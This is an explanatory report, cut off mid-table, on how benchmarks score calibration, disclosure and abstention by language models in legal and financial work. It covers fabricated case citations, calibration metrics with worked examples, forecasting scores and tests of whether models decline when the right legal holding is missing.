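# How benchmarks measure calibration, disclosure and the handling of ambiguity in legal and financial AI

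## What calibration, disclosure and ambiguity mean in legal and financial work

A benchmark for a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) is a fixed set of questions with a method of marking the answers. Most benchmarks mark only correctness. In law and finance, some researchers also measure how a model handles uncertainty. They check whether its confidence matches its accuracy (calibration), whether its answers cover risks and limits (disclosure), and whether it identifies questions that have more than one right answer (ambiguity). People in both fields act on answers they often cannot check themselves, and lawyers and financial advisers have long worked under rules about this sort of conduct.

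The best-known legal failure is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline in a New York federal court. The plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT to research their opposition to the airline's motion to dismiss. According to Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, their filing contained at least six decisions that do not exist, with quotations and internal citations. When opposing counsel and the court challenged them, the lawyers stood by the cases and handed in copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

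A financial answer can mislead even when every figure in it is correct. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?" This Indian mutual fund has two plans, Direct and Regular, with the same portfolio but different fees. Over the same three years, the Direct plan returned 14.72% a year and the Regular plan 13.97%, a difference of about 29,300 rupees on an investment of one million. If an investor in the Regular plan is told 14.72%, the figure is correct only for the other plan, but a checker who compares it with the fund's records will pass it. Yadav and colleagues call this *frame collapse*, which means that the model commits to one interpretation of the question without establishing or stating it.

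### The terms

*Calibration* is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from the statistician Philip Dawid, in which a weather forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. The definition applies to groups of answers, so a single answer cannot be well or badly calibrated. A mediocre model can be perfectly calibrated if, for instance, it is right half the time and states 50% confidence in each answer.

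*Abstention* means declining to answer, or saying that none of the offered answers is correct. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) gives a legal example. A court opinion cites a case called *In re Bernal*, and the model has to pick from a list the holding that the court is citing *Bernal* for. Demir replaced the true holding with a similar one from another case and added the option "None of these", which was then the correct answer. All six of the text-generating models he tested chose the substitute.

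An *underspecified question* omits a fact on which the correct answer depends. For example, the answer to "How long do I have to appeal?" depends on the court and the kind of case. An *ambiguous question* has two or more defensible readings that lead to different correct answers. "Did large-cap funds beat the Nifty?" is ambiguous because the Nifty 50, an Indian share index, has a price version and a total-return version that also counts dividends. In one test item from Yadav and colleagues, the large-cap category returned 8.2%, compared with 7.6% for the price version and 8.9% for the total-return version, so the answer is yes for the price version and no for the total-return version.

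Missing information and ambiguity are not always easy to separate. The HDFC question omits the plan, and "returns" could also mean the growth of a lump sum or the return on monthly instalments. Yadav and colleagues call both problems "underspecified". The distinction is still useful for scoring, because the user often has to supply a missing fact, whereas a model can usually lay out two readings by itself.

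Yadav and colleagues treat a gap in a question as important only if filling it differently would change the answer by more than the reporting tolerance. They rank the acceptable responses to such gaps. If the model knows the investor's situation, it should answer for that situation. Otherwise it should state the basis it used and name the alternatives. If the plan is unknown, for example, it should give labelled answers for both plans. It should ask the user only when it has no basis for an answer, and decline when the data cannot supply one.

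*Disclosure* means telling the user, unprompted, about assumptions, risks, limits or conflicts of interest that bear on the answer. An example is "This is the Direct plan; the Regular plan returned 13.97%." *Hedging* means qualifying an answer with words of doubt or warnings, whether or not the doubt is warranted. An example is putting "past performance does not guarantee future results" under every answer, regardless of content. That warning is sound enough, but it does not help the investor find out which figure is theirs.

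A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another with the same answers. Suppose it answers a hundred questions about fund returns, always giving the Direct-plan figure with 95% confidence, and 95 of its figures match the records. Measured against the records, it is well calibrated. But if half the people asking hold the Regular plan, about half received the wrong figure for their own money, and the model never mentioned that there were two plans. Measured against what each person needed, the model is also poorly calibrated, because it was 95% confident and only about half its answers were right. The result therefore depends on what the benchmark's designer counts as correct.

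### The professional duties behind them

Much of the vocabulary comes from the rules of the legal and financial professions, which bind people and firms, not software. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which US states adopt in their own versions. Rule 3.3, on candor toward the tribunal, forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of law to a court or leave one uncorrected. It also requires the lawyer to disclose directly adverse authority from the controlling jurisdiction if the other side has not. Rule 1.4 requires the lawyer to explain a matter as far as the client reasonably needs to make informed decisions. This is about as close as the Model Rules come to requiring calibration, since a client deciding whether to settle needs to know how strong the case is.

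In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what the specific tool they use can and cannot do, and how much they must check its output depends on the tool and the task. They must review the output, including citations, and correct its errors before submitting anything to a court. They must tell the client about the tool if the client asks or if its output will influence a significant decision in the case.

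Rule 3.3 covers what a lawyer does "knowingly", and a lawyer who trusted a chatbot may not have known that the case was invented. Newer rules and proposals focus on whether citations were checked. In October 2026, Demir described a State Bar of California proposal to amend its candor rule so that lawyers must verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Under a Texas proposal, whoever signs a filing represents that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a change to one state's court rules that requires the authorities in filings to be verified as real and accurate.

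For US brokers, the nearest counterpart is Regulation Best Interest, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2019. Registered investment advisers owe a separate fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. Before or when making a recommendation to a retail customer, a broker must disclose in writing all material facts about the scope and terms of the relationship, including fees, and about conflicts of interest associated with the recommendation.

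The regulation's care obligation bears on underspecified questions. A broker must understand the risks, rewards and costs of a recommendation and have a reasonable basis for believing that it serves the customer's interest, given their investment profile. That profile includes age, tax status, time horizon and risk tolerance. A broker who guesses these details risks breaching the obligation, but a model that guesses them gets full marks on an ordinary benchmark if its guesses match the question-writer's. Yadav and colleagues point out that India's regulator holds firms responsible for what their AI tools tell customers.

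### The court record

Charlotin's database is the best public record of what happens in court when people fail in these duties. Demir counts 2,203 matters in it, 1,264 of them from 2026. The software vendor Vaquill, which checked the page on 12 October 2026, gives 2,184 as of the 10 October update, including 1,492 in the United States. Small differences are expected because Charlotin keeps revising the list, and "about 2,200" is a fair summary. The total has grown quickly, from 149 in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and to 1,455 on 17 May 2026, according to Charlotin's own page.

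Charlotin includes a case only when the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, except for some judicial decisions where the use of AI remains an allegation. Fake citations that nobody noticed are therefore missing. The count can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI and got right. Its growth reflects both wider use of the tools and greater suspicion among judges. eDiscovery Today doubts the second explanation, arguing that better detection should also have turned up many older cases. That argument seems weak, since courts have little reason to reopen filings from 2023 to check the citations.

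In 933 of the matters, by Demir's count, somebody cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. This is the most interesting figure for benchmark designers because checking that the case exists will not catch the error. The *Bernal* answer above made the same kind of mistake. The problem also extends beyond chatbots. In October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking propositions from an AI tool in Westlaw, a commercial legal database, without confirming them. Demir cites an evaluation in which research tools of this type hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

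### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom were at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, explain such inventions in two steps. The first concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge amount of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern and appear very rarely. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text has no errors. Citations to obscure cases seem similar, although the theorem covers a stylised setting and not law reports.

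Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases. The second step of the argument is that this happens less than one would hope because accuracy scoring rewards guessing. It gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing has an expected score of $p$ and abstaining has an expected score of 0. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score whenever $p$ is above zero. A request for clarification also scores 0, so the same scoring discourages a model from asking what an ambiguous question means.

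This is mathematically trivial, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, but it matters because so many benchmarks have this form. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. On the tenth, WildBench, an AI judge (a language model that grades another model's answer) scores answers from 1 to 10, and an honest "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains a fabrication. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made many fewer errors.

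The incentive follows from arithmetic, but it is harder to establish whether it is the main reason hallucinations persist. Kalai and colleagues ran an experiment on four leading models of late 2025, in which each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This reduced all four models' errors but also lowered their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. The experiment shows that the pressure exists on trivia questions, but not how far real developers have given in to it. Hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain, as OpenAI's own summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, points out.

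### The confidence threshold

The remedy is old and familiar from school exams: take marks off for wrong answers. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and an error $-L$. A guess that is right with probability $p$ then has the expected score

$$p - (1-p)L.$$

This is above zero exactly when $p > L/(1+L)$. So every penalty implies a threshold of confidence below which a model should keep quiet. Call it $t = L/(1+L)$ and solve for the penalty:

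$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

To get answers only when a model is more than 75% sure, an examiner sets $t = 0.75$ and deducts $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points per error. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives this penalty as 2, which the 2026 version corrects.) A guess with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, worse than the 0 for abstaining. Over ten such guesses, the model's expected total would be −6, compared with +6 under accuracy scoring.

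| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0.50 |

Giving a mark of $t$ for abstaining and 0 for an error creates the same incentive on a different scale, and Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because it is easier to explain to the model. If the penalty is hidden, the model has no indication of how cautious to be, and a model tuned for one penalty will lose marks under another. Kalai and colleagues therefore write the scoring rule into each question, which they call an *open rubric*. Under open rubrics, the fix that had looked bad on accuracy improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. Without the fix, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than answering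 "I don't know" to every question.

The algebra does not determine what $t$ should be in legal or financial work. A wrong citation can end up in a filing, while an unnecessary abstention means one more lookup for a lawyer, so the threshold should presumably be high. But Demir knows of no empirical estimate of how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention in legal research, and uses illustrative values.

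The rule also depends on an accurate estimate of $p$. If a model estimates an 80% chance of being right when the true figure is 60%, it will answer at $t = 0.75$. Its estimate implies an average gain of 0.2 points a question, but it will lose 0.6 on average.

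## Measuring whether stated confidence matches correctness

To test calibration, a benchmark needs a correctness mark and a confidence score for each answer. The mark comes from the answer key. The confidence score is harder to get because a language model produces text and has no single built-in confidence in what the text claims. Researchers use three main methods to obtain a score, and the choice can change the result a great deal.

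### Where the confidence value comes from

The first source is *token probabilities*. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the researcher can simply read off the probability of the letter the model chose. For longer answers, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, average the logarithms of the token probabilities and convert the result back to a number between 0 and 1:

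$$\text{confidence} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th token. The method takes little compute because it needs only one answer. But these probabilities measure how likely the wording is, not whether the answer is true. For example, probability is split between "New York" and "the State of New York" even if the model gives no probability to any other state.

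*Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 20 models on science questions. It found that instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, pushes most of the probability onto a single option and makes it a less reliable guide to correctness. In *VERDI* (2026), a study of AI judges, token probabilities on three public test sets were above 0.999 for at least 99.4% of the items, so they were almost useless for distinguishing doubtful answers from safe ones. Token probabilities worked much better on some of the study's internal data.

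The second method is to ask the model how confident it is. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) requires a letter from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100 for every question. However, the stated probability is itself generated text. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were consistently more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the user gave the answer and as high as 60% when the model did.

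The third method is *agreement among repeated answers*. The researcher turns up the model's randomness setting (its *temperature*), asks the same question, say, ten times, and counts how many of the ten answers match the main answer. Seven matches give a confidence of 70%. Müller and colleagues found this the best calibrated of the methods they compared, while the confidence numbers that models stated were systematically biased. It also requires the most computation. Because it measures consistency, a model that repeats the same mistake ten times gets a confidence of 100%.

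The last two methods work in principle for any closed model, meaning one that users can reach only through the provider's service, because they need only questions and answers. Token probabilities are available only if the provider returns them. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, say that commercial services typically don't, although *VERDI* used token probabilities from GPT-4.1-mini, a closed OpenAI model. A benchmark that compares many closed models will therefore usually have to rely on stated numbers or repeated answers.

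Lawyers and chatbots usually express confidence in words such as "probably" and "I believe" rather than percentages. To turn such words into numbers, Tao, Yeh and colleagues had four models write sentences at five levels of confidence and sampled 10,000 of them. Crowd workers rated how confident each sentence sounded, from 0 to 100. After discarding careless ratings, the researchers kept 1,622 sentences for testing and trained a small model to predict the average rating. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 when prompted to do the same task.

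The average hides disagreement between readers. Tao, Yeh and colleagues concede that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70%. A mapper that assigns it 50% may match neither what the writer meant nor what a reader understands.

A model's measured calibration also depends on the prompt and on how its confidence is read. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the average gap between the confidence expressed by Claude Sonnet 4's hedging words and its accuracy was 54 percentage points by default. When the prompt told the model to hedge if unsure, the gap fell to 20 points. When Claude Sonnet 4 stated its confidence as a number, the gap was 49 points. The instruction to hedge made almost no difference to GPT-5, whose gap stayed at 47 points.

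### Three scores and a worked example

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. Ten bins of equal width is a common choice. Within each bin it compares average confidence with the share of right answers, then averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

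where $n_b$ of the $N$ answers fall in bin $b$. The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

*AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half:

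$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

Perfect separation gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. For ECE and Brier, lower is better.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about court cases. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. In the first group accuracy is 75%, a gap of 15 points. In the second, accuracy is exactly 60% and there is no gap. So

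$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.09.$$

For the Brier score, a right answer at 90% confidence adds $0.1^2 = 0.01$ and a wrong one adds $0.9^2 = 0.81$. At 60%, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total for the 100 answers is $45(0.01) + 15(0.81) + 24(0.16) + 16(0.36) = 22.2$, so the score is the average, 0.222.

AUROC compares each of the 69 right answers with each of the 31 wrong ones, which makes 2,139 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 720 pairs, and the two are tied in 1,059. Counting each tie as half gives $(720 + 529.5)/2139$, or about 0.58, slightly better than chance.

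The table compares this model with three others, each of which also answers 100 questions.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on sixty answers, 60% on forty | 69% | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 |
| 69% on every answer | 69% | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 |
| 75% on the sixty, 60% on the forty | 69% | 0 | 0.209 | 0.58 |
| Random guesses among four options, 25% on each | 25% | 0 | 0.188 | 0.50 |

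The second model has perfect ECE and a better Brier score than the first, but its confidence can't help a lawyer find the 31 wrong answers among the hundred, because it labels every answer 69%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this as the standard reason for reporting AUROC alongside ECE. The first model's confidence helps a little, since a lawyer who checks only the forty answers marked 60% will find 16 of the 31.

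So a low ECE shows that a model's average confidence is about right within each bin, but not that its confidence helps identify which answers to doubt. This matters because people want to rely on a low ECE when deciding which answers to review. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), a paper on corporate knowledge and legal accountability, argues that a low ECE may give companies and courts enough assurance to rely on a model, since a company can then set a rule such as "review anything with a predicted risk above 20%". The second model gives every answer a predicted risk of 31%, so any such rule would send either all of its answers to review or none.

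Calibration and discrimination also do not reliably go together in practice. Tao, Dong and colleagues measured 80 models and found almost no correlation between ECE and AUROC when they estimated confidence from the models' hedging words.

The third row shows the first model after every 90% is relabelled as 75% to correct its overconfidence. ECE drops to zero, while AUROC stays the same because it depends only on the order of the answers. A developer with enough marked examples can fix a consistent bias this way, but relabelling cannot repair a model that ranks its answers badly.

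The Brier score is sensitive to both problems. If an answer's true chance of being right is $p$ and the model states $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero only when $q = p$, so a model gets its best expected score by stating its true belief. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*. But the first term, $p(1-p)$, is largest for answers with a 50% chance of being right and shrinks for answers that are almost certainly wrong. This is why the random guesser in the last row, *ConfidenceBench*'s baseline, gets a better Brier score than three models that are right 69% of the time. A model that deliberately answered wrongly with 0% confidence would score a perfect 0. The Brier score of a model's own answers therefore means little without the model's accuracy.

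ECE has two smaller defects. It does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) also subtracts accuracy from average confidence. For the first model that is 78% minus 69%, or 9 points of overconfidence. In one of the paper's question sets, which has four difficulty levels, overconfidence increased with difficulty. ECE is also unreliable on small samples. If a perfectly calibrated model has ten answers in each of ten bins, chance alone will produce an ECE of around 0.1, so ECE on a legal benchmark of a hundred questions can hardly be used to distinguish a well-calibrated model from a mediocre one.

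Benchmarks also need a rule for scoring refusals. *ConfidenceBench* treats a refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are. Tao, Yeh and colleagues leave refusals out of ECE and count them as zero confidence in AUROC, so figures from the two studies are not comparable.

### Calibration on questions about court cases

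Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) made the best-known legal measurement in *Large Legal Fictions*. They drew 5,000 cases from each level of the US federal courts (the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts) and put up to fourteen kinds of question to four models. Some were simple, such as whether a case exists, which court decided it or who wrote the majority opinion. Others concerned whether the court affirmed or reversed the decision below, or whether one case agrees with another. They report calibration for seven kinds of question, all with a short answer on record.

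Three of the four models were closed and their token probabilities were not available, so Dahl and colleagues estimated confidence from how consistently each model answered. They took the model's most likely answer to a question, asked the question ten more times at a higher temperature, and used the share of new answers that matched the first as the model's confidence. The results below pool the questions with recorded answers.

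| Model | Wrong answers | ECE | ECE after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58% | 0.190 | 0.033 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 0.099 | 0.051 |
| PaLM 2 | 72% | 0.057 | 0.049 |
| Llama 2 | 88% | 0.421 | 0.035 |

All four models were overconfident. GPT-4 was the most accurate but was worse calibrated than GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. Dahl and colleagues conclude from this that GPT-4's errors are more likely to mislead. That may be true, but ECE can't establish it because it averages over right and wrong answers together. They report no AUROC.

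Two individual results are stranger than the averages. When asked for the citations of district court cases, PaLM 2 got almost every one wrong, yet its ECE was 0.002, which indicates near-perfect calibration. Its answers kept changing, so its measured confidence was close to zero, as was its accuracy. But a user who asked once would have seen a single made-up citation, with no sign that the next attempt would produce a different one. Llama 2's wrong answers, by contrast, were consistent. When the prompt included worked examples, it denied that any real case in the test existed and gave the same answer on nearly every attempt. Its ECE on those questions was over 0.99.

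The last column shows the effect of *Platt scaling*, which uses marked answers to fit a curve from raw confidence to corrected confidence. It improved all four models and brought Llama 2 from 0.421 to 0.035, but it did this by compressing all of Llama 2's confidence values into the range from 0 to 0.3. Those low values fit a model with an 88% error rate, but they are not much more useful than the constant 69% above.

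These models date from 2023, so the figures should not serve as estimates for current systems. Later evidence on law is more scattered. Tao, Dong and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and found that confidence separated right from wrong answers less well in law, history, philosophy and psychology than in mathematics, physics, biology and health. The average difference in AUROC was more than 10%. Exam questions differ from case research, but the pattern fits the idea that models' confidence is less reliable for recall than for reasoning. Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* examines calibration in models that choose among case holdings.

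*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) had three chatbots rate their confidence in a legal conclusion from 1 to 10 and counted the cases in which a wrong conclusion came with high confidence. The rate was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. This is a useful measure of danger, but it depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A chatbot that gives every answer a 10 will still have a low rate if it is seldom wrong. The paper cautions that the figures are not a formal estimate of calibration.

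### FinBench

Financial forecasts are convenient for testing calibration because they can be checked against the market, often within hours. The difficulty is keeping the outcome from the model beforehand. *FinBench* (Ghosh and Devarakonda, 2026) proposes a benchmark with a *time gate*, which gives the model only prices, headlines and other data timestamped no later than the time of the forecast, $T$. This prevents easy mistakes, such as including the day's closing price in the data for a midday forecast.

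The gate controls what goes into the prompt, but it cannot remove what a model learned in training, and Ghosh and Devarakonda do not discuss this. A model trained on text from after the test date may have read how the market closed, so the safest version of the test would use only test dates after every model's training ended.

At 9:30, 12:30 and 15:30 New York time, the model forecasts how a share price will move by 15:55. It gives the probability of a rise and a range that should contain the return 80% of the time. It can also write an explanation, which does not count towards the score.

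The probability gets a Brier score, which FinBench then compares with a simple baseline:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}_{\text{model}}}{\text{Brier}_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The baselines are a constant 50% forecast, which has a Brier score of 0.25, the recent share of rises, and a rule based on short-term momentum. A negative skill score means the model did worse than the baseline. Because the forecast is about the market, not the model's own answer, a model cannot improve its Brier score by deliberately choosing wrong answers.

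The range gets a *Winkler score*, which is the width of the range plus, if the return falls outside it, ten times the distance by which it missed. A lower score is again better. For a range from −1% to +1%, a return of 0.5% gives a score of 0.02, which is just the width. A return of 1.5% misses the range by 0.005, which adds 0.05 and brings the score to 0.07. A wider range from −2% to +2% would have scored 0.04 both times. The score thus penalises ranges that are too wide to be informative or too narrow to reliably contain the return.

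FinBench is still mostly a design. Its pilot covers three shares (Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia) on one day, 15 January 2025, with 33 forecasts from six models. GPT-4o made nine of them, got the direction right every time and had a Brier score of 0.100. Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-V3 were each wrong about Microsoft in the morning, with 55% and 56% confidence respectively, and got negative skill scores for those forecasts. Ghosh and Devarakonda describe the pilot as a check that the scoring works and draw no conclusions about which model is better.

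A well-calibrated forecaster who says 55% will be wrong 45% of the time, so one wrong forecast at 55% is not evidence of overconfidence. GPT-4o's score is what a forecaster would get by putting about 68% on the right direction each time. A forecaster who recklessly put 99% on the same nine directions would have got a better score, almost zero. The pilot also reports that 83% of returns fell inside GPT-4o's morning ranges, but with three forecasts the only possible shares are 0, 33, 67 and 100%. The paper does not explain the 83% figure, which should not be relied on.

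*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) provides broader evidence on forecasting. OpenAI's o3 had a Brier score of 0.135, slightly better than the crowd's 0.149 but far worse than the experts' 0.023. The models did worse on economic questions than on political ones and were typically overconfident, especially about events they rated as likely. GPT-4.1 was close to calibrated at stated probabilities up to about 70%, but its accuracy fell sharply above that.

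### Why overconfidence loses money

Ghosh and Devarakonda's case for measuring calibration rests on how investors choose the size of a bet. The *Kelly rule*, which John Kelly published in 1956, gives the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. In a bet at even odds, where the investor either doubles the stake or loses it, the rule is to stake the fraction $2p - 1$ of one's wealth, where $p$ is the chance of winning. If the investor stakes the fraction $f$ and the true chance is 52%, the average growth per bet, in logarithms, is

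$$G(f) = 0.52\ln(1+f) + 0.48\ln(1-f).$$

An investor who correctly believes 52% stakes 4%. One who takes the word of an overconfident model and believes 65% stakes 30%.

| Believed chance | Stake | Growth per bet | Wealth after 52 wins and 48 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4% | +0.08% | 108% of the start |
| 54% | 8% | about 0 | 100% |
| 65% | 30% | −3.5% | 3% |

Both investors have the same information about direction and win 52 bets out of 100, but the first gains a little and the second loses nearly everything. This happens because losses and gains of the same percentage don't cancel. After a 30% gain and a 30% loss, the investor has $1.3 \times 0.7 = 0.91$ of the original wealth, and an edge of two percentage points is far too small to make up for the 9% loss.

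Across many such investors, average wealth would rise because a few would have a long run of luck and become very rich, but the typical investor would still be close to ruin. Halving the second investor's stake to 15% would still lose about 0.5% per bet. With an edge this small, even believing the chance of winning is 54% when it is 52% is enough to wipe out the growth.

The Brier score is proper, so it will detect this error, but only after many forecasts. Its expected value is 0.2496 for the forecaster who says 52%, 0.2665 for the one who says 65%, and 0.25 for a coin flip. It would take about 330 independent forecasts for the second forecaster's shortfall against the coin flip to reach two standard errors. FinBench's pilot has a tenth of that number, and forecasts for the same shares on the same day are far from independent, so a serious test of calibration in finance needs many days of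 trading.

### Answers with many claims

All these scores need one confidence value for each answer and one judgement of its correctness, but legal and financial work rarely comes in that form. A memo on whether a tenant can break a lease may state which law applies, cite three cases, summarise a clause, calculate a deadline and recommend a course of action. Some of this may be right and some wrong, and lawyers may disagree about the rest.

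Asking for a single confidence score for a whole memo does not work well, because the reader cannot tell whether the score applies to each claim or to the memo as a whole. If a memo contains ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. A score of 95% could therefore be well calibrated for each claim but badly overconfident for the memo.

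Token probabilities get less informative as answers get longer, because averaging them can hide a single uncertain token. If a model gives every token in a 200-token answer a probability of 0.99, the average confidence is 0.99. If one of those tokens, the digit that decides a filing deadline, instead has a probability of only 0.1, the average still only falls to about 0.98.

A different difficulty with agreement is that someone must decide whether two long answers agree. For five kinds of question with free-text answers, such as the central holding of a case, Dahl and colleagues asked each model twice and had GPT-4 check whether the two answers contradicted each other. A contradiction means at least one answer is wrong, but the method misses cases where both are wrong in the same way, so it gives only a minimum error rate. Dahl and colleagues did not calculate ECE for these questions because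 that requires knowing which answers are right.

Müller and colleagues measured calibration on 685,000 long responses, each a chain of reasoning that ended in a single option or number. They chose questions of this kind because calibration scores need an answer that can be checked. Their finding that agreement works best may not carry over to a memo with no final answer to compare.

The obvious alternative is to split a long answer into separate claims and score each one. ECE would then give a wrong date in the background section the same weight as a wrong deadline. It would also count claims as separate evidence when they depend on the same premise. If the memo applies the wrong state's law, most of what follows is wrong for that reason. And ECE can score only the claims a model makes, so if the memo never mentions that the tenant must give notice by a certain date, the omission does not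 affect the calibration score.

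## Testing whether models decline when legal authority is missing

A benchmark designer can avoid much of the trouble of interpreting and marking long answers by asking a closed question, such as which of five statements describes the ruling in a cited case. Deleting the correct statement turns the question into a test of abstention, because choosing any of the remaining statements is an error. Demir used this method in *Commit or Abstain?* to test whether models would cite a wrong authority when the right one was missing.

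### Removing the right answer from CaseHOLD

Demir started from CaseHOLD, a dataset of passages from US court opinions. When American judges cite a case, they often summarise its holding in brackets, for example "(holding that consideration exists where a customer must visit the store)". Each CaseHOLD passage has this summary removed and comes with five candidates, the one the judge wrote and four similarly worded ones from other citations. The test set has 5,314 passages.

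Each model answered the questions as published, then a version with "none of these" added as a sixth option. In 1,670 randomly chosen items (31%), Demir also replaced the correct holding, as in the *In re Bernal* example, so that the sixth option became correct. He chose the replacement worded most like the removed holding, with a cap on similarity to exclude near-copies. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the replacements averaged 0.28 and CaseHOLD's own wrong options averaged 0.30, so the replacements don't stand out.

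This gives two error rates. The *wrong-pick rate* is how often the model chose a holding on the 1,670 items that listed no correct one. The *false-abstention rate* is how often it chose "none" on the other 3,644 items, which did list the correct holding. Neither rate means much alone, since a model that always abstains never makes a wrong pick. For example, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had a wrong-pick rate of only 21.8% before Demir trained it for the task, but it also abstained on 58.1% of the items that listed a correct holding.

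### Decision models and generative models

The main comparison covers six ordinary generative models and four *decision models*. A decision model is built on a language model, but it returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. For a CaseHOLD item, it might give 0.5 to one holding, 0.3 to "none" and the rest to the other holdings. TypeSafe introduced this type of model in September 2026 with Jev, which it trains to make these probabilities match outcomes. The other three decision models are Perplexity's pplx-decider, Liquid AI's d1-ultra and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions.

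Most of the generative models were small and inexpensive. Demir ran them at the lowest reasoning setting above none, which limits how much a model reasons before answering (GPT-4o-mini has no such setting), and let them reply only with the letter of an option. The largest models might do better with time to reason.

| Model | Type | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, altered | Wrong-pick rate | False-abstention rate |
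|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 78.3% | 63.9% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 88.2% | 78.4% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 84.9% | 73.6% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 88.1% | 73.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 72.2% | 58.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 74.6% | 60.8% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | Generative | 70.9% | 57.0% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
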